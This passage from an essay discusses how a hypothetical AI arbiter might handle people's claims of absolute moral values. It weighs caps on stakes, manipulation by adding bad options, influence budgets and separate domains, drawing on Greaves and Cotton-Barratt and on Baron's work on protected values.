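M has to be finite for the cutoff to be useful, although some people will say that 180 is absurdly low because overriding an absolute value is infinitely bad. As M grows, F ÷ (F + M) approaches zero, so with an infinite M the AI would have to treat a claim as hard if there were any chance that it was absolute. The AI can never completely rule this out, even for an obvious bluff. If two absolutes conflict, F is infinite too and the cutoff is undefined.

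Philosophers call a similar problem fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of enormous stakes determines a decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't suffer but devotes nearly all her time and money to helping them because there are about 10¹⁹ of them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether this is a mistake. Heiyau's stakes are finite, so she would stop if she thought insect suffering was improbable enough. If M is infinite, any probability above zero is enough to determine the decision.

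Caps are the simplest solution. The AI could set the same maximum value of M for everyone, for instance by treating the gap between each person's best and worst outcomes as equally large. This stops anyone from dominating the bargain by claiming infinite stakes. But the choice of cap can decide the result. When F is 20, a cap of 20 gives a cutoff of 0.5 and a cap of 1,980 gives a cutoff of 0.01, and no experiment can show which cap is right.

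People might also manipulate the gap by proposing terrible options. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a donor gives some weight to a theory that counts the welfare of all species. The theory rates three charitable projects at 10, 15 and 20. A fourth project, which would inject rats with random chemicals in the hope of curing migraines, gets −50. Adding it widens the gap between the best and worst ratings from 10 to 70. If the AI then shrinks every theory's gap to the same size, the differences between the three serious projects become one seventh as large, even though nobody would choose the fourth. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest leaving out any option that is worse than another according to some theory and no better according to the rest.

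Budgets make people choose which values to protect. Each resident gets the same amount of influence and has to use some of it for every constraint she claims. This extends proposals to give each moral theory a fixed number of delegates or a share of the resources.

A budget can stop a party in the worked bargain from vetoing an option without giving anything up. When shares were fixed, A gained 10 units by falsely claiming an absolute. If A must instead give B 15 units for a ban on X, A ends up with 35 units, less than the 40 it would get by telling the truth, so it no longer gains by lying. Someone who really can't accept X will still give up the 15 units. A transfer of 30 would leave B no worse off than if X were allowed, but A would keep only 20 units. Any transfer above 10 would stop this particular lie, but the AI would have to guess the amount because it doesn't know how much A would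 really lose if X were allowed.

People might object that a budget makes them rank things they consider beyond price. Baron and Leshner's participants rarely reached a deadlock when two of their protected values conflicted, which is some evidence that people could manage it. A budget would be much harder on someone who considers nearly everything protected. A budget could also encourage extortion, since B might threaten to start practicing X just to collect the charge. The AI would have to refuse to compensate people for giving up things they had taken up only as a threat.

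Separate domains avoid the conflict by letting people live under different rules. One part of town could ban construction on graves while another allowed it. This works well for rules about a person's own acts and for values that concern her community. It also reduces the harm if the AI misjudges a claim, because a needless ban would apply only among people who wanted it.

But many people with protected values do not want to limit those values to their own neighborhood. Most of Lim and Baron's absolutists thought that people everywhere must try to stop the violation. Giving such people their own territory would leave them with a duty to interfere in everyone else's. Some disputes also concern a single thing that nobody can divide or replace. The town has one river and one burial ground, and if the barrier must go through the graves, drawing a line between neighborhoods will not help.
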